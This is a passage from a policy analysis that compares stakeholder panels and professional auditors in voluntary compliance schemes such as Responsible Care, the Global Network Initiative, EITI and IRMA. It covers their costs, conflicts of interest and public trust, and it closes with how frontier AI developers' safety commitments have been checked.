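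The team met again in February 2013, and Chemtura passed with Holt dissenting. Elmira Advocate's *Dissenting Opinion Re* (2013) quotes his explanation that sources of contamination remained on the property and that the company refused to dispose of them properly. He wrote that the public would take the result as an endorsement that put Chemtura on par with much better companies. He added that, as the committee's chair, he could not ignore the opinions of the residents he represented.

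The blogger, a local campaigner involved in the groundwater dispute for more than two decades, calls the second meeting a "do over" after a failure. He admits he can only speculate about what the association and the company discussed in between. Chemtura may have corrected some problems or supplied more evidence. Another of his Elmira Advocate posts, *Why Chemtura Does Not Deserve Verification Under Responsible Care* (2013), objects to companies choosing friends and supporters to represent the community. This is an allegation, but the concern is reasonable, as the Indonesian experiment showed when officials close to a road project chose who received the comment forms.

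Chemtura thought the other side had the conflict of interest. Its safety manager, Dwight Este, spoke to the industry's advisory panel in May 2013, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *National Advisory Panel Headline Minutes* (2013). He argued that an earlier public committee had helped the company improve its environmental performance and plan the clean-up. After a new mayor was elected in 2010, he said, the council replaced that committee with members who seemed to be the mayor's own choices, knew less about the clean-up and treated the company as an adversary.

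Both sides could be partly right. Holt had first-hand knowledge and reported a serious concern, but he also said he was voting as a representative. The Kimberley rule that reviewers act in a professional capacity would forbid this, but in Elmira, representing residents was much of the reason for having a community member on the team. The scheme had not made clear whether he was there to judge the evidence or to speak for the town. Nor had it made clear to everyone involved who made the final decision.

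The dispute does show one advantage of a mixed panel. Although the dissent did not change the verdict, residents learned that a reviewer disagreed, and why, because a member with a public position of his own was willing to tell them.

### An auditor and a panel at the same company

Chemtura's next review, in December 2015, is more useful for comparing the two methods. The company already held a certificate under RC14001, a US standard for chemical companies' management systems. The review team therefore relied on professional auditors for the subjects the certificate covered and concentrated on the rest.

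According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Verification Report* (2015), the certificate did not address several key parts of the Canadian code on accountability to the public. The three reviewers, one of whom represented the township, listed four findings that required action:

- The company had to extend its dialogue with the community beyond the committees and local groups it already dealt with. This included making sure that people near each site knew what to do in its worst-case accident.
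- Its emergency plans needed to cover threats such as an armed attacker.
- Its plans for keeping critical operations running had gaps.
- It needed a formal system for promoting Responsible Care by name.

The finding on worst-case accidents concerned the safety of people outside the company, which the professional certificate had not properly covered. The finding on promotion mainly benefited the industry's brand. A mixed panel also works from a list of requirements, and whoever writes the list can add requirements that serve their own interests.

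The comparison shows that a competent audit can miss something that matters to local people if the standard does not cover it. It does not prove that the panel was more observant than the auditors, because the two worked to different criteria, and auditors with the Canadian list might have found the same gaps.

Follow-up was uneven. In 2011, reviewers told Chemtura to deal with the risk to people using recreation facilities near its other Ontario plant, who might not recognise the warning siren or have anywhere to shelter. By 2015 the company had helped distribute information, but nobody had solved the shelter problem. The team moved the matter from "findings requiring action" to "works in progress". It then declared the whole review complete after another meeting in June 2016, without further involvement from the reviewers.

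Outsiders could sometimes achieve more through persistence than through a scheduled review. According to minutes of the association's advisory panel, discharges from two member companies seriously violated the federal fisheries law in 1992. Daniel Green, then a panel member, got the attention of the association's board by comparing one company's conduct with the ethical code it had signed. One of the two companies eventually brought its plant into compliance, and the other closed its plant and moved to Louisiana. The minutes describe Green's influence as considerable, though the companies also faced legal pressure.

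### Why Canada replaced its panels

The Canadian panels made it harder for the association to recruit and keep members. In 2013 its managers reported a sharp rise in the number of companies leaving or thinking of leaving. Companies gave several reasons, including fees, but many with foreign headquarters wanted the association to accept the US system, which used professional auditors. One company in Sarnia had joined the American association instead. Bob Masterson, who presented the problem to the advisory panel, said companies would leave over the requirement to develop a worst-case accident scenario.

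The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada was already worried about what it would lose by accepting other audits. Masterson told the panel that US auditors were unsure how to handle community dialogue, and that dialogue declined as soon as a company left the Canadian scheme. Some panel members feared that accepting other audits would dilute the programme, while others thought it would cease to exist without some flexibility.

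The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada eventually chose auditors over mixed panels. Its *Responsible Care Commitments* (2025) requires members to obtain certification to one of two US standards. The review of CCC Sulphur Products was the company's tenth and last under the old system. In February 2026, the association's *Canada and U.S. Chemistry Leaders Strengthen Responsible Care through MOU* (2026) described the US model as the "exclusive pathway" for its members. The association's stated reasons were fewer duplicate audits, more available auditors and clearer expectations for companies that operate in both countries.

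Some of the public element remains. Companies with Canadian operations must ask their auditors to examine additional Canadian commitments, including the worst-case scenario, and to interview local community representatives. They must also provide a report that the association can publish. But residents, who used to help write the findings and could dissent from them, now give evidence to the reviewer instead.

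The change reveals a weakness of demanding reviews in a voluntary regime. Companies that dislike the review can leave, so an association that depends on their membership has a reason to make it easier. The change is not evidence that auditors check companies better, because the association's stated reasons were mostly convenience and consistency.

### Security forces and workplace safety

The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which date from 2000, bring together governments, companies and civil society but do not include site visits. They cover how oil, gas and mining companies work with the soldiers, police and private guards who protect their operations. Member companies report on their conduct to the member governments and campaign groups and present their work for discussion. These meetings can expose a weak policy, but the governments and campaign groups depend heavily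 on what the company tells them. Amnesty International left in 2013 because it thought the scheme had failed to develop strong ways of holding companies to account.

Since 1982, the Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) have offered workplaces with good safety systems an exemption from routine inspections. OSHA staff lead review visits to these workplaces, often with trained volunteers from other companies in the programme. Workers take part in interviews, but the review teams include no one from civil society.

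The volunteers bring practical knowledge and let OSHA review more sites than its staff could alone, but they come from companies that benefit from the programme's reputation. In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the Government Accountability Office found that the agency's controls could not ensure that only qualified sites took part. Files often did not record how OSHA had responded to deaths at member sites, and the agency had not properly assessed whether the programme worked. These findings mostly concern OSHA's management and do not show that the volunteers were lenient, but they mean the exemption from inspections rested on weaker evidence than it should have.

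### Are the failures typical?

In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), MSI Integrity examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies. It concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies accountable for abuses, protecting people's rights or giving victims a remedy. It still saw value in them as places for learning, dialogue and building trust.

The study is a useful warning that giving civil society a seat does not prove people are protected. Campaigners on a panel in Geneva or London may know little about a particular mine or farm, and the people who live beside it seldom have a seat. The record of the Kimberley Process supports the study's doubts about enforcement.

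However, the study's conclusion goes too far as a verdict on mixed panels, because a scheme can check reasonably well whether a company kept a promise while neglecting to give victims a remedy. Much of the study's evidence concerns how the initiatives were designed and governed, and that evidence cannot show what would have happened to workers and communities without them.

The study is also weaker evidence about panels than its subject suggests, because most initiatives of this kind leave the inspections to auditors. When an initiative misses an abuse, the fault may lie with the board that wrote the rules, the auditor who visited, or the company that chose and paid the auditor.

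## Schemes in which auditors collect evidence and a mixed board decides

In the Global Network Initiative (GNI), auditors collect evidence about technology companies, and a mixed board decides whether those companies have kept their promises. The companies promise to respect users' free expression and privacy when a government demands personal data, orders them to remove content or restricts communications. GNI started in 2008, and its founding members included Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

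The board includes representatives of companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), investors and academia, but not governments. This suits the subject, because a company would find it hard to explain how it resisted a ministry's demand with that ministry present. In the Kimberley Process, by contrast, only governments can make decisions.

### From accreditation to the assessor's report

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) describes the current procedure, which GNI introduced for its fifth cycle of assessments. A new member assesses itself after a year, and from then on an outside assessor examines it every two to three years.

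Only organisations that GNI has accredited can do these assessments. Applicants pay a fee, submit the CVs of the people who will lead the assessments, and show that they know human rights and auditing. They also attend GNI's training and sign an agreement that GNI can end if they seriously violate it. In 2021/22 there were 11 accredited assessors, and companies used six of them, including the accounting firm Deloitte and the law firm Foley Hoag, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023).

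A company can choose any assessor from the pool. The company and the assessor then agree privately on the fee, the timetable and the countries to cover. If a GNI member raises a new concern about the assessor's independence, the board settles it by a simple majority vote.

The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* adds that assessors must follow a policy on gifts and charge no more than customary fees. For 12 months after an assessment, the people who carried it out may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. But assessments are at least two years apart, so the ban ends well before the next one and an assessor can still hope for repeat business.

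The assessment has two parts. The process review covers whether the company has the staff, policies and procedures to carry out GNI's principles. Its questions include when employees must refer a difficult demand to their superiors, and whether the company asks governments to put demands in writing. The company may draft most of the answers, and may reuse text from its last assessment where nothing important has changed. The assessor must verify those answers and is responsible for the whole report. Only the assessor may draft the sections on access to information, the company's weaknesses and its response to earlier recommendations.

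The second part typically consists of eight case studies that examine how the procedures worked in practice. GNI suggests that four concern particular government demands and that at least two others show how the company looked for human rights risks in advance. A working group of non-company members proposes cases, but the company and the assessor make the final choice. If they reject a proposal, the assessor must explain why in the report. The company may also draft the case studies, except for the assessor's comments. *Adapting GNI's Assessment Process to Meet Evolving Expectations* (Aung, 2024) explains that, for the fifth cycle, GNI also wanted assessors to use case studies to examine how companies check the risks of their AI features.

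Assessors interview staff and read internal documents, which they can sometimes view only on an employee's screen. The company then reviews the draft report twice. It can correct errors, suggest changes and remove confidential material, and assessors need the company's express permission to include anything that is not public. Assessors must state whether they had enough access and describe any withholding that materially affected their work.

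### The committee, the board and the public

In the first four cycles, the board reviewed every report itself. Aung (2025) explains in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* that GNI has since grown from 22 members to more than 100, and that reviewing 11 companies at about the same time had become a heavy load. GNI therefore spread the assessments out and gave the initial decision to a task force from its accountability committee, which any member can join after training.

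The task force's members have three weeks to read the report online, but they may not download or print it. They then spend at least an hour questioning the company and its assessor. The assessor leaves before the vote, and the company cannot take part in it.

A favourable finding needs the votes of two-thirds of the task force and at least half of the members from each constituency. The Global Network Initiative's sample voting form has 12 seats: six for companies, three for NGOs, two for academics and one for an investor. On such a task force, the six companies cannot approve another company alone, because approval takes eight votes. The outside members have more power than their share of the seats suggests, because two of the three NGOs, or the investor alone, could prevent approval.

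The six outside members have less power to obtain an unfavourable finding, which the form also treats as a super-majority decision. Read literally, the form requires eight votes, including at least three from companies, so the outside members could not obtain this finding alone even if they all agreed. The form has no option for a vote in which neither finding gets enough support.

The board makes the final decision. If the task force has found against a company, the company, the assessor and the task force's members can attend that part of the board's meeting. A company whose assessment reveals a compliance problem must develop a plan to correct it. The board can also place a company under special review for 120 days or longer, and can ultimately expel it.

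The public learns much less than the board does. GNI's annual report gives the board's finding on each company and some general lessons, but a company can have any non-public information about itself left out. GNI combines the cases it publishes and makes most of them anonymous. Each company also publishes its own account of the outcome, in any format. GNI tells companies to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass" in these accounts.

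### What "good faith" leaves unproven

The advice about wording is sensible, because the board decides whether a company is making a "good faith" effort to implement GNI's principles "with improvement over time". It does not certify that the company kept all its promises. A company with weak procedures can meet this test if it is working on them. GNI prefers the test to a fixed rating because changes in technology and law would soon make a rating out of date. Its members also range from search engines to makers of network equipment, so a single list of detailed requirements would not suit them all.

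However, readers can learn little from the finding about how often a company protected its users. The Global Network Initiative states that the case studies are not a representative sample and that the assessment is not a judgment of how a company handled any individual case. Under the newer toolkit, reviewers can consider a company's conduct in specific cases, but only as part of its whole record.

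A company may receive thousands of government demands between assessments. Suppose it mishandles one in twenty. An assessor who examined four demands at random would have an 81 percent chance (0.95⁴) of finding none that was mishandled. GNI's cases are not chosen at random. NGOs can propose notorious cases, which are more likely to reveal a problem, but not cases they have never heard of. Random sampling from the company's own log of demands would help cover the cases that nobody outside the company knows about.

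### A record without failures

No company is known to have failed in the first four cycles. The board approved all three companies in 2013/14. It approved all five in 2015/16, when the Global Network Initiative (2016) still called them "compliant" but defined the word as making good-faith efforts. It approved all 11 in 2021/22, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments*.

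The 2018/19 cycle also covered 11 companies, according to Media Rights Agenda's *GNI Publishes Assessment Report of Member Companies*. One was Vodafone, whose *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment* describes a favourable finding from March 2019. The fifth cycle was due to cover 15 companies, including newcomers such as Zoom and Cloudflare, with results appearing in GNI's annual reports for 2025 and 2026.

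These approvals do not show that the reviewers are lenient, because companies that expect to fail can stay out of GNI, and the self-assessment gives new members time to fix their weaknesses. But a company that is trying can also meet the test easily. Outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation matters, because the assessors' reports are confidential and the procedure does not include a backcheck.

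The first cycle drew criticism from the digital rights group Access Now, then called Access. Its *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* praised the effort but objected that the companies had proposed the cases, from a set only they knew. The companies had also withheld information from the assessors, citing legal privilege and trade secrets. Access Now wanted assessors to have full access wherever the law allowed. It also wanted outside members to have a larger role in choosing cases, and it called for published recommendations for each company and public reports on whether companies followed them.

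GNI has met some of these demands. In 2021/22, 68 of the 88 cases addressed suggestions from outside members, and the public report discussed each company separately and gave examples of the recommendations where GNI thought this feasible. But companies can still withhold privileged material and trade secrets. They must tell the board within a year what they have done about the recommendations, but need not include this in their public accounts.

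### Why the Electronic Frontier Foundation left

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, resigned from GNI in October 2013, before the first cycle's results came out. Earlier that year, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had revealed how the US National Security Agency obtained data from large technology companies. The law prevented those companies from discussing much of this, even with other GNI members. In its resignation letter, the EFF said it was no longer comfortable taking part while companies might be concealing compromises that the government had forced on them. It also doubted that any audit, however independent, would uncover secret government access.

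The EFF's objection applies to mixed panels as much as to auditors, because neither can check what the law forbids a company to reveal. GNI accepts this limit, and notes in its report on the 2021/22 cycle that some companies must keep certain US national security orders secret. Even so, every assessor in that cycle reported having enough access to do the job. They may well have had enough to judge a company's procedures, but that does not mean they knew how much data governments had obtained.

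### Taking the choice of reviewer away

Under GNI, the party under review still chooses the reviewer, a problem that the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has dealt with. The EITI asks countries to disclose what oil, gas and mining companies pay their governments. In each country, a group from government, industry and civil society runs the programme. A reviewer, called a validator, checks the country's progress against the EITI's rules, and an international board, which includes governments, decides the outcome.

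Under the early rules, the national group that ran the programme also hired the validator who would judge it. All three constituencies had seats on the group, but this did not remove the conflict of interest, because all of them could want a good result for a programme they had built together. The EITI's 2013 standard made its international secretariat responsible for hiring and managing validators. The secretariat also has a reason to be lenient, since it wants countries to stay in the initiative, but it has less at stake in any one country's result.

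The EITI also shows that a mixed board can punish a member. In March 2017 its board suspended Azerbaijan because the government had not done enough to let civil society groups work freely, and Azerbaijan left the initiative almost immediately. But the restrictions were widely known, so the case is weak evidence that validators find hidden breaches.

### A community panel after the verifier

The Mining Association of Canada started the Towards Sustainable Mining programme in 2004 to improve the industry's poor public reputation, and made participation a condition of membership. Companies grade their own mines each year on matters such as the storage of mining waste and relations with Indigenous communities. Every three years, each company hires an outside verifier to check its grades. A panel that includes Indigenous, community, environmental and labour representatives then selects a few companies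 and questions them about their results.

Towards Sustainable Mining is not strictly a two-stage scheme, because the panel does not decide the grades. Panel members therefore cannot trade votes over a company's result, but they can still ask whether a good grade reflects what people near the mine care about. If they think a verifier has been too generous, they can do little beyond criticising the company and pressing for a tougher standard.

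### Which conflicts the two stages remove, keep and add

A two-stage design makes a false pass harder to buy. A GNI assessor cannot sell one, because the board decides whether a company passes. The assessor's report also goes to campaigners and academics who follow the company, and they may notice if it leaves out a well-known scandal. This makes exposure more likely for breaches that outsiders have heard of, but hardly more likely for others.

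The company still chooses and pays the assessor who collects the evidence, so the conflict of interest remains. An assessor may be able to keep the client without lying, just by asking fewer questions. The board cannot fully make up for this. If an assessor reports 60 percent of a company's breaches and the board recognises 90 percent of those, the scheme catches 54 percent. A perfect board would raise that only to 60 percent, unless its members learned of other breaches themselves.

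GNI could reduce the payment conflict without changing the rest of its procedure. It already has a pool of accredited assessors, so it could assign them at random and pay them from a central fund, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The EITI's experience suggests that a voluntary scheme can at least take over the hiring. GNI's latest changes mostly aim at efficiency. For example, Aung writes that assessors may now draw on the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. This avoids duplicate work, but the platforms also pay for those audits, so both sources of evidence have the same payment conflict.

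The mixed board adds role conflicts, because company representatives vote on other companies, including competitors and companies that will later vote on them. In its fifth cycle, GNI created another conflict by letting companies ask the accountability committee for advice on a difficult case and later use that case as one of their eight case studies. Committee members may then have to judge conduct they recommended, although early advice may do users more good than criticism two years later.

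Having competitors on the board can also reduce the evidence it sees. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) acknowledges that companies may withhold trade secrets because other companies' representatives will read the reports. In an ordinary audit, a company could show such material to an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could use it to reach a verdict. A GNI assessor may see it too, but can pass it on to the board only if the company agrees. GNI could let only the outside members read a fuller version of the report, but companies would then have to trust campaigners with their secrets, and company representatives would vote on less evidence than the other members.

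## Evidence on cost and on public trust

Companies usually pay the full price of an audit, while a mixed panel often relies on time donated by its members or their employers, so panels look cheaper than they are. Reviewers' fees also exclude the company's own preparation, which may cost more than the review itself.

### What audits cost

Some of the clearest cost figures come from mining. Several stakeholder groups jointly govern the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA), a voluntary scheme in which each mine hires and pays an approved auditor. According to IRMA's *Assessment Manual for Mines* (2022), an initial audit was likely to cost $80,000 to $150,000, depending on the mine's location and complexity. A mine that wants credit for fixing problems straight away pays extra for the auditor to verify the fixes.

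The mine also pays an annual fee to the scheme itself. IRMA's *Administration Fee Policy* (2025) sets this fee at $3,750 for mines with revenue below $100 million, rising to $10,750 for those above $1 billion. The fee helps pay for overseeing the auditors and handling complaints, and IRMA can reduce or waive it for a mine that would struggle to pay.

The total cost is much larger than the price of an audit. *Responsible Mining for the Energy Transition* (Klock McCook, Buzwani and Mohanty, 2026) reports figures from four mines working towards IRMA's standard. Preparing for and undergoing the audits cost an average of $600,000 per mine, ranging from $400,000 to $700,000. This included the companies' own baseline studies, and all four mines planned a second audit to verify improvements. Even two audits at the top of IRMA's 2022 range would account for only half of the average. Changing the mines'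 practices to meet the standard, including staff time, cost another $800,000 on average.

The figures come from only four mines, the companies reported their own costs, and IRMA helped find the participants. Still, they suggest that switching from an auditor to a panel would save a company less than one might expect from the auditor's fee, since the company would still have to gather evidence and fix its problems.

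The $1.4 million IRMA process added about 0.1 percent to the mines' average construction cost of $1.18 billion. Klock McCook and colleagues point out that a board may consider such sums modest while a site manager with a tight budget examines them closely. The manager may then press for a cheaper audit, even though the company could easily afford a thorough one.

US rules on financial controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, provide a larger set of figures. Auditing these procedures resembles a compliance review of a company's safety procedures. All listed companies must assess their own controls, and the larger ones must also obtain an auditor's opinion on them. Among 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor requirement, audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change, according to the Government Accountability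 Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). The sample does not represent all US companies, and auditors do not bill separately for this work, so the increase only approximates its price.

Some companies pay far more than the median. Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens* quotes the chief executive of Arcutis, a maker of skin treatments, who told Congress that the company had spent $11 million on the requirement. He said it had roughly doubled the auditor's fees and that outside specialists cost about another $500,000 a year. He was arguing for lighter rules. The $11 million also covers several years, so it is not comparable with a one-year increase in fees.

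More thorough testing explains part of the cost. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the regulator's growing demands. The regulator's officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their inspection approach had stayed consistent. Both accounts may be accurate if auditors now apply the same standard more cautiously.

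Smaller companies pay less in total but more in proportion to their assets, because some of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Homewood and colleagues expect the same problem in AI, where a review could be too expensive for a small developer with few managers to spare.

### What panel reviews cost

Panels rarely have a comparable price list, so the best available measure of their cost is time. Benson describes the usual Kimberley Process visit as five people working for a week, or about 25 person-days on site. The first visit to the United States took less time, despite the size of the country's economy. JCK's *First U.S. Kimberley Process Review Visit Takes Place* describes six people meeting officials and the diamond industry over three days, or 18 person-days.

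Members' time has a cost even when they don't bill for it. At an assumed rate of $1,000 per person per day, a visit that takes 25 person-days would use $25,000 of labour, before counting travel expenses or the time spent preparing for the visit and writing the report.

The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's account, reproduced by Rubel & Ménasché, describes taking part in reviews as "voluntary", with members of the scheme covering their own costs. Calling the reviewers unpaid volunteers is slightly misleading, since a government official can presumably draw a salary during the visit. The coalition complains that because nobody shares the costs, civil society and industry bear a disproportionate part of them. A large government can spare an official for a week far more easily than a small campaign group can spare one of its staff.

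The table brings together the main figures. The amounts cover different tasks and should not be added up or ranked.

| Review | Money or time | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| IRMA initial audit | $80,000–150,000 | The mine |
| IRMA annual fee | $3,750–10,750 | The mine |
| Preparing for and undergoing IRMA audits | $600,000 on average at four mines | The mine |
| Auditor's opinion on US financial controls | Median fee increase of $219,000 in the first year | The company |
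| Kimberley review visit | About 25 person-days on site | The governments and organisations that send reviewers |

The best-known cost figure for panels that review companies comes from Bob Dickinson, who ran Delmar Chemicals and chaired the Canadian chemical industry's association. The association's panels included members of the public. In *Responsible Care* (Dickinson and Paton, 2003), he called the reviews tough and said that his company spent "hundreds of thousands of dollars", plus "enormous amounts of human resources", to meet the challenge. This seems to include the cost of running the company well enough to pass, not just the cost of the panel. It is more comparable to the combined figure for the four mines, and it likewise suggests that preparation costs more than the visit. Dickinson was also promoting the programme to an audience of chemists, so he had reason to stress how demanding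 it was.

### What a small budget does to a review

A low fee limits how much an auditor can check. Suppose a company has 200 safety controls and is neglecting two of them. An auditor who can afford to test 40 controls at random has a 36 percent chance of testing at least one of those two. If the company negotiates the fee down by half and the auditor tests only 20, the chance falls to 19 percent. The auditor can be honest in both cases, and the two reports may look much the same to a reader. In Gujarat, where plants paid well below the cost of proper pollution measurements, the low price probably also led some auditors to invent readings.

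IRMA explicitly allows a mine to save money by asking the auditor to skip parts of the standard, but the mine then scores zero on those parts. A mine therefore cannot improve its score by leaving a weakness out of the audit. The rule does not stop an auditor from spending too little time on the parts that remain.

Panels can run short of time too. Three Chemistry Industry Association of Canada reviewers had a checklist of 185 items for CCC Sulphur Products. If they had divided the items among themselves and worked two eight-hour days, they would have had about 16 minutes per item, even without the plant tour or meetings. They sensibly concentrated on a few subjects, including the choice of a new executive contact, but readers of a review like this cannot be equally confident about all 185 items.

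An unfunded seat causes a different problem by affecting who takes part. According to the civil society coalition's account, some Kimberley members join many reviews and others never join any. The reviewers are therefore likely to come from organisations with money to spare or a strong interest in the result. Groups from poorer countries, which may know the mining areas best, are the most likely to be absent unless somebody pays for them. The scheme's fund for groups from the global South helps with this. If the reviewed party paid instead, that would solve the attendance problem but give the panel a financial conflict of interest.

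The coalition also complained of late reports and little or no follow-up. A plausible cause is that reviewers are unpaid and have little time to write once they return to their regular jobs. Smillie proposed a small permanent secretariat to manage the monitoring and a multi-donor trust fund to help countries correct the problems reviewers found. Both would cost money, but without them a scheme may pay for visits that achieve little.

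### The cost of a leak

A review can also expose a company's secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Third parties include many businesses besides reviewers, so the count does not measure how often reviews lead to leaks. Even if such leaks are rare, one that exposed a frontier AI developer's trained model or security weaknesses could be very serious.

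A panel can increase this risk by giving more people access. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of leaking something important, the chance of a leak would be about 3 percent for a team of three auditors and 11 percent for a committee of 12. The risk also depends on members' motives. A competitor can use a trade secret directly, and an official may owe a duty to a government that wants it. But an audit firm that serves several developers holds secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

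The company can track which files reviewers open, keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room and limit each reviewer to the material needed for one task. These precautions take staff time and slow the work. The company can also show reviewers less, which is cheaper and safer but gives them a weaker basis for their verdict. Reviews can also find security faults, so Homewood and colleagues think reviews may prevent more harm than they cause.

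### Whom investors and buyers believe

Investors' behavior suggests that they value an auditor's opinion, though this evidence does not compare auditors with mixed-stakeholder panels. In 2012, Congress exempted many newly listed companies from the audit of financial controls and relaxed some of their other disclosure duties. Studies that GAO reviewed found that investors then faced more uncertainty about these companies and bought their newly listed shares at a bigger discount. But the law changed several rules at once, so the missing audit opinion may explain only a small part of these effects.

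People asked directly about the value of audits gave mixed answers. In a survey of 14 biotechnology executives, respondents thought the auditor's opinion improved their financial controls, the reliability of their accounts and, to a lesser extent, investor confidence. Representatives of two credit rating agencies told GAO that a voluntary audit of controls would raise their confidence in a company's reports, while a third agency said it might not affect the company's rating. Both groups were small and specialized, and the executives were judging a service their own industry pays for.

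Professional readers can also trust reviews by peers. When accounting firms reviewed one another, the firms that received bad published opinions lost clients. This suggests that readers will use a review by insiders if it gives a clear verdict and the readers have something at stake.

Buyers of minerals can choose between schemes, and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the coalition Lead the Charge have both scored the same five. Mercedes-Benz rated each scheme on 11 features, including the mix of stakeholders, the independence of auditors and transparency. Lead the Charge, which assesses carmakers' supply chains from a civil society perspective, used overlapping criteria. Klock McCook and colleagues report both sets of scores as percentages of the maximum.

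| Scheme | Mercedes-Benz | Lead the Charge |
|---|---|---|
| International Council on Mining and Metals | 18% | 16% |
| Towards Sustainable Mining | 76% | 38% |
| Copper Mark | 82% | 50% |
| Aluminium Stewardship Initiative | 82% | 59% |
| IRMA | 97% | 88% |

The carmaker and the campaigners ranked the schemes in almost the same order but disagreed about how good the middle three were. Towards Sustainable Mining has a community panel, yet the carmaker scored it twice as high as the campaigners did. Including outsiders evidently does not guarantee that outside groups will trust a scheme. IRMA, which scored highest with both, combines paid auditors with mixed-stakeholder governance and publishes its audit results.

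The scores measure how each scheme is designed, and neither group tested whether the auditors' findings were true. Mercedes-Benz also requires or encourages its suppliers to undergo IRMA audits, so it has a reason to view them favorably. Even so, the table suggests that audits and panels need not compete for trust, since the scheme that both groups preferred uses elements of each.

### What the public and officials think

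Most people will never see a review, though investors and carmakers read them as part of their work. Canada's chemical industry had included members of the public in its reviews since the 1990s, yet Dickinson and Paton acknowledged in 2003 that the public generally still had a low opinion of the industry. Dickinson claimed that experts in environmental sustainability ranked the industry first or second, but he did not name a survey. If he was right, the reviews had not closed the gap between expert and public opinion. They may still have improved public opinion, since nobody knows what people would have thought without them.

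These cases are a poor basis for predicting whom the public would trust to test an AI system. A poll that asked about "independent experts" would be ambiguous, because respondents could be thinking of a private auditor, a university, a government laboratory or a panel. A better question would name the reviewer, state who pays and describe who can see the results. An experiment could separate trust in the reviewer from trust in the evidence by giving everyone the same report but changing the name of the reviewer at random.

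Officials' views of peer review are also hard to establish from the Kimberley record, and neither Benson nor Smillie surveyed them. Benson, who was defending the scheme, reports that many countries welcome visits. Smillie, who was trying to reform it, wrote that trust and respect were often missing from its meetings, and that delegates might not be free to depart from their governments' positions.

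### Are panels more legitimate and audits more accurate?

The evidence does not support a general rule that panels are more legitimate than audits, or that audits are more accurate than panels. Both beliefs are common and plausible, because affected groups take part in panels and experts carry out audits. Legitimacy here means that people accept a body's right to judge, even when they dislike the verdict.

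Expert auditors can miss a lot. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had warned about the financial controls of only 34 percent of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66 percent had received favourable opinions, which changed only after the problems were public. In a separate study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported a serious weakness beforehand in 36 cases (28 percent).

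These figures exclude every company where an audit prevented the error, so they make auditors look worse than they are. They also come from audits with legal backing and decades of practice, which an audit of a voluntary safety promise would lack. Having experts conduct a new kind of audit is not enough reason to assume it will do better.

Part of the difficulty is that auditors were judging procedures. Cunningham (2025) told Congress that a company can have strong controls and wrong accounts, or weak controls and correct ones. Similarly, an AI developer could follow every step of its testing procedure and still misjudge how dangerous a model is. A compliance review would correctly report that the developer kept its promise, but many readers would probably take that to mean the model was safe.

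The right mix of members is also not enough to make a panel legitimate. Affected people may have little reason to accept its verdict if the seats go to whoever can afford to attend, or if the findings stay secret. A panel sometimes also needs outside expertise to be believed. The Kimberley Process required an independent survey of how many diamonds the Republic of Congo's geology could yield before it would readmit the country. Even a representative group of diplomats and campaigners could not have settled that question by discussion.

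### When a trusted check does harm

People who trust a weak check may stop taking precautions of their own. Suppose 10 companies in 100 are breaking a promise, and an auditor catches 34 percent of the breaches and makes no false accusations. Between six and seven of the 10 will pass, so about 7 percent of the companies that pass are in breach, compared with 10 percent of all companies before the audit. Passing is some evidence of compliance, but far weaker evidence than a reader who takes it as proof would assume.

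Suppose customers had been making their own enquiries, which caught half of the breaches. If they keep doing so, and the enquiries and the audit work independently, only about three of the 10 companies escape detection. If they rely on the certificate instead, between six and seven escape, up from five before the audit existed. The audit then leaves customers worse off, even though the auditor was honest and caught some real breaches.

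Homewood and colleagues list a false sense of security as one risk of reviewing AI developers. The Kimberley Process shows how a scheme can encourage one. In a March 2009 letter, its chair praised the arrangement under which Venezuela had suspended itself, calling it proof of "the willingness of the KP family to stand together". According to Smillie, all of Venezuela's diamonds were entering the world market illegally at the time, and the scheme had given the country no practical help. A jeweller who trusted the chair's letter would have had less reason to ask where a stone came from.

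## How frontier AI developers' claims have been checked so far

Outsiders have checked frontier AI developers in many ways since 2025, but they have rarely reviewed the developers' compliance. Most have tested models or judged whether a company had enough evidence to call its risks low.

### What the frameworks promise

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists what a framework should contain. The company should explain how it will look for risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and state how much risk it will accept. It should also specify its safeguards in advance and name who makes decisions and who checks them.

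Much of this consists of if-then rules, such as a promise to add safeguards once a model's score on a biological weapons test passes a threshold. Stelling and colleagues also want a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as filters stopping 99 percent of attempts to extract dangerous knowledge. If the company cannot meet the standard, the framework should commit it to pausing development or release.

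The frameworks began as voluntary promises. A European code of practice and a California law now refer to them, but the companies still write most of their content.

### Scoring companies from public documents

The simplest check requires no cooperation from the company. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

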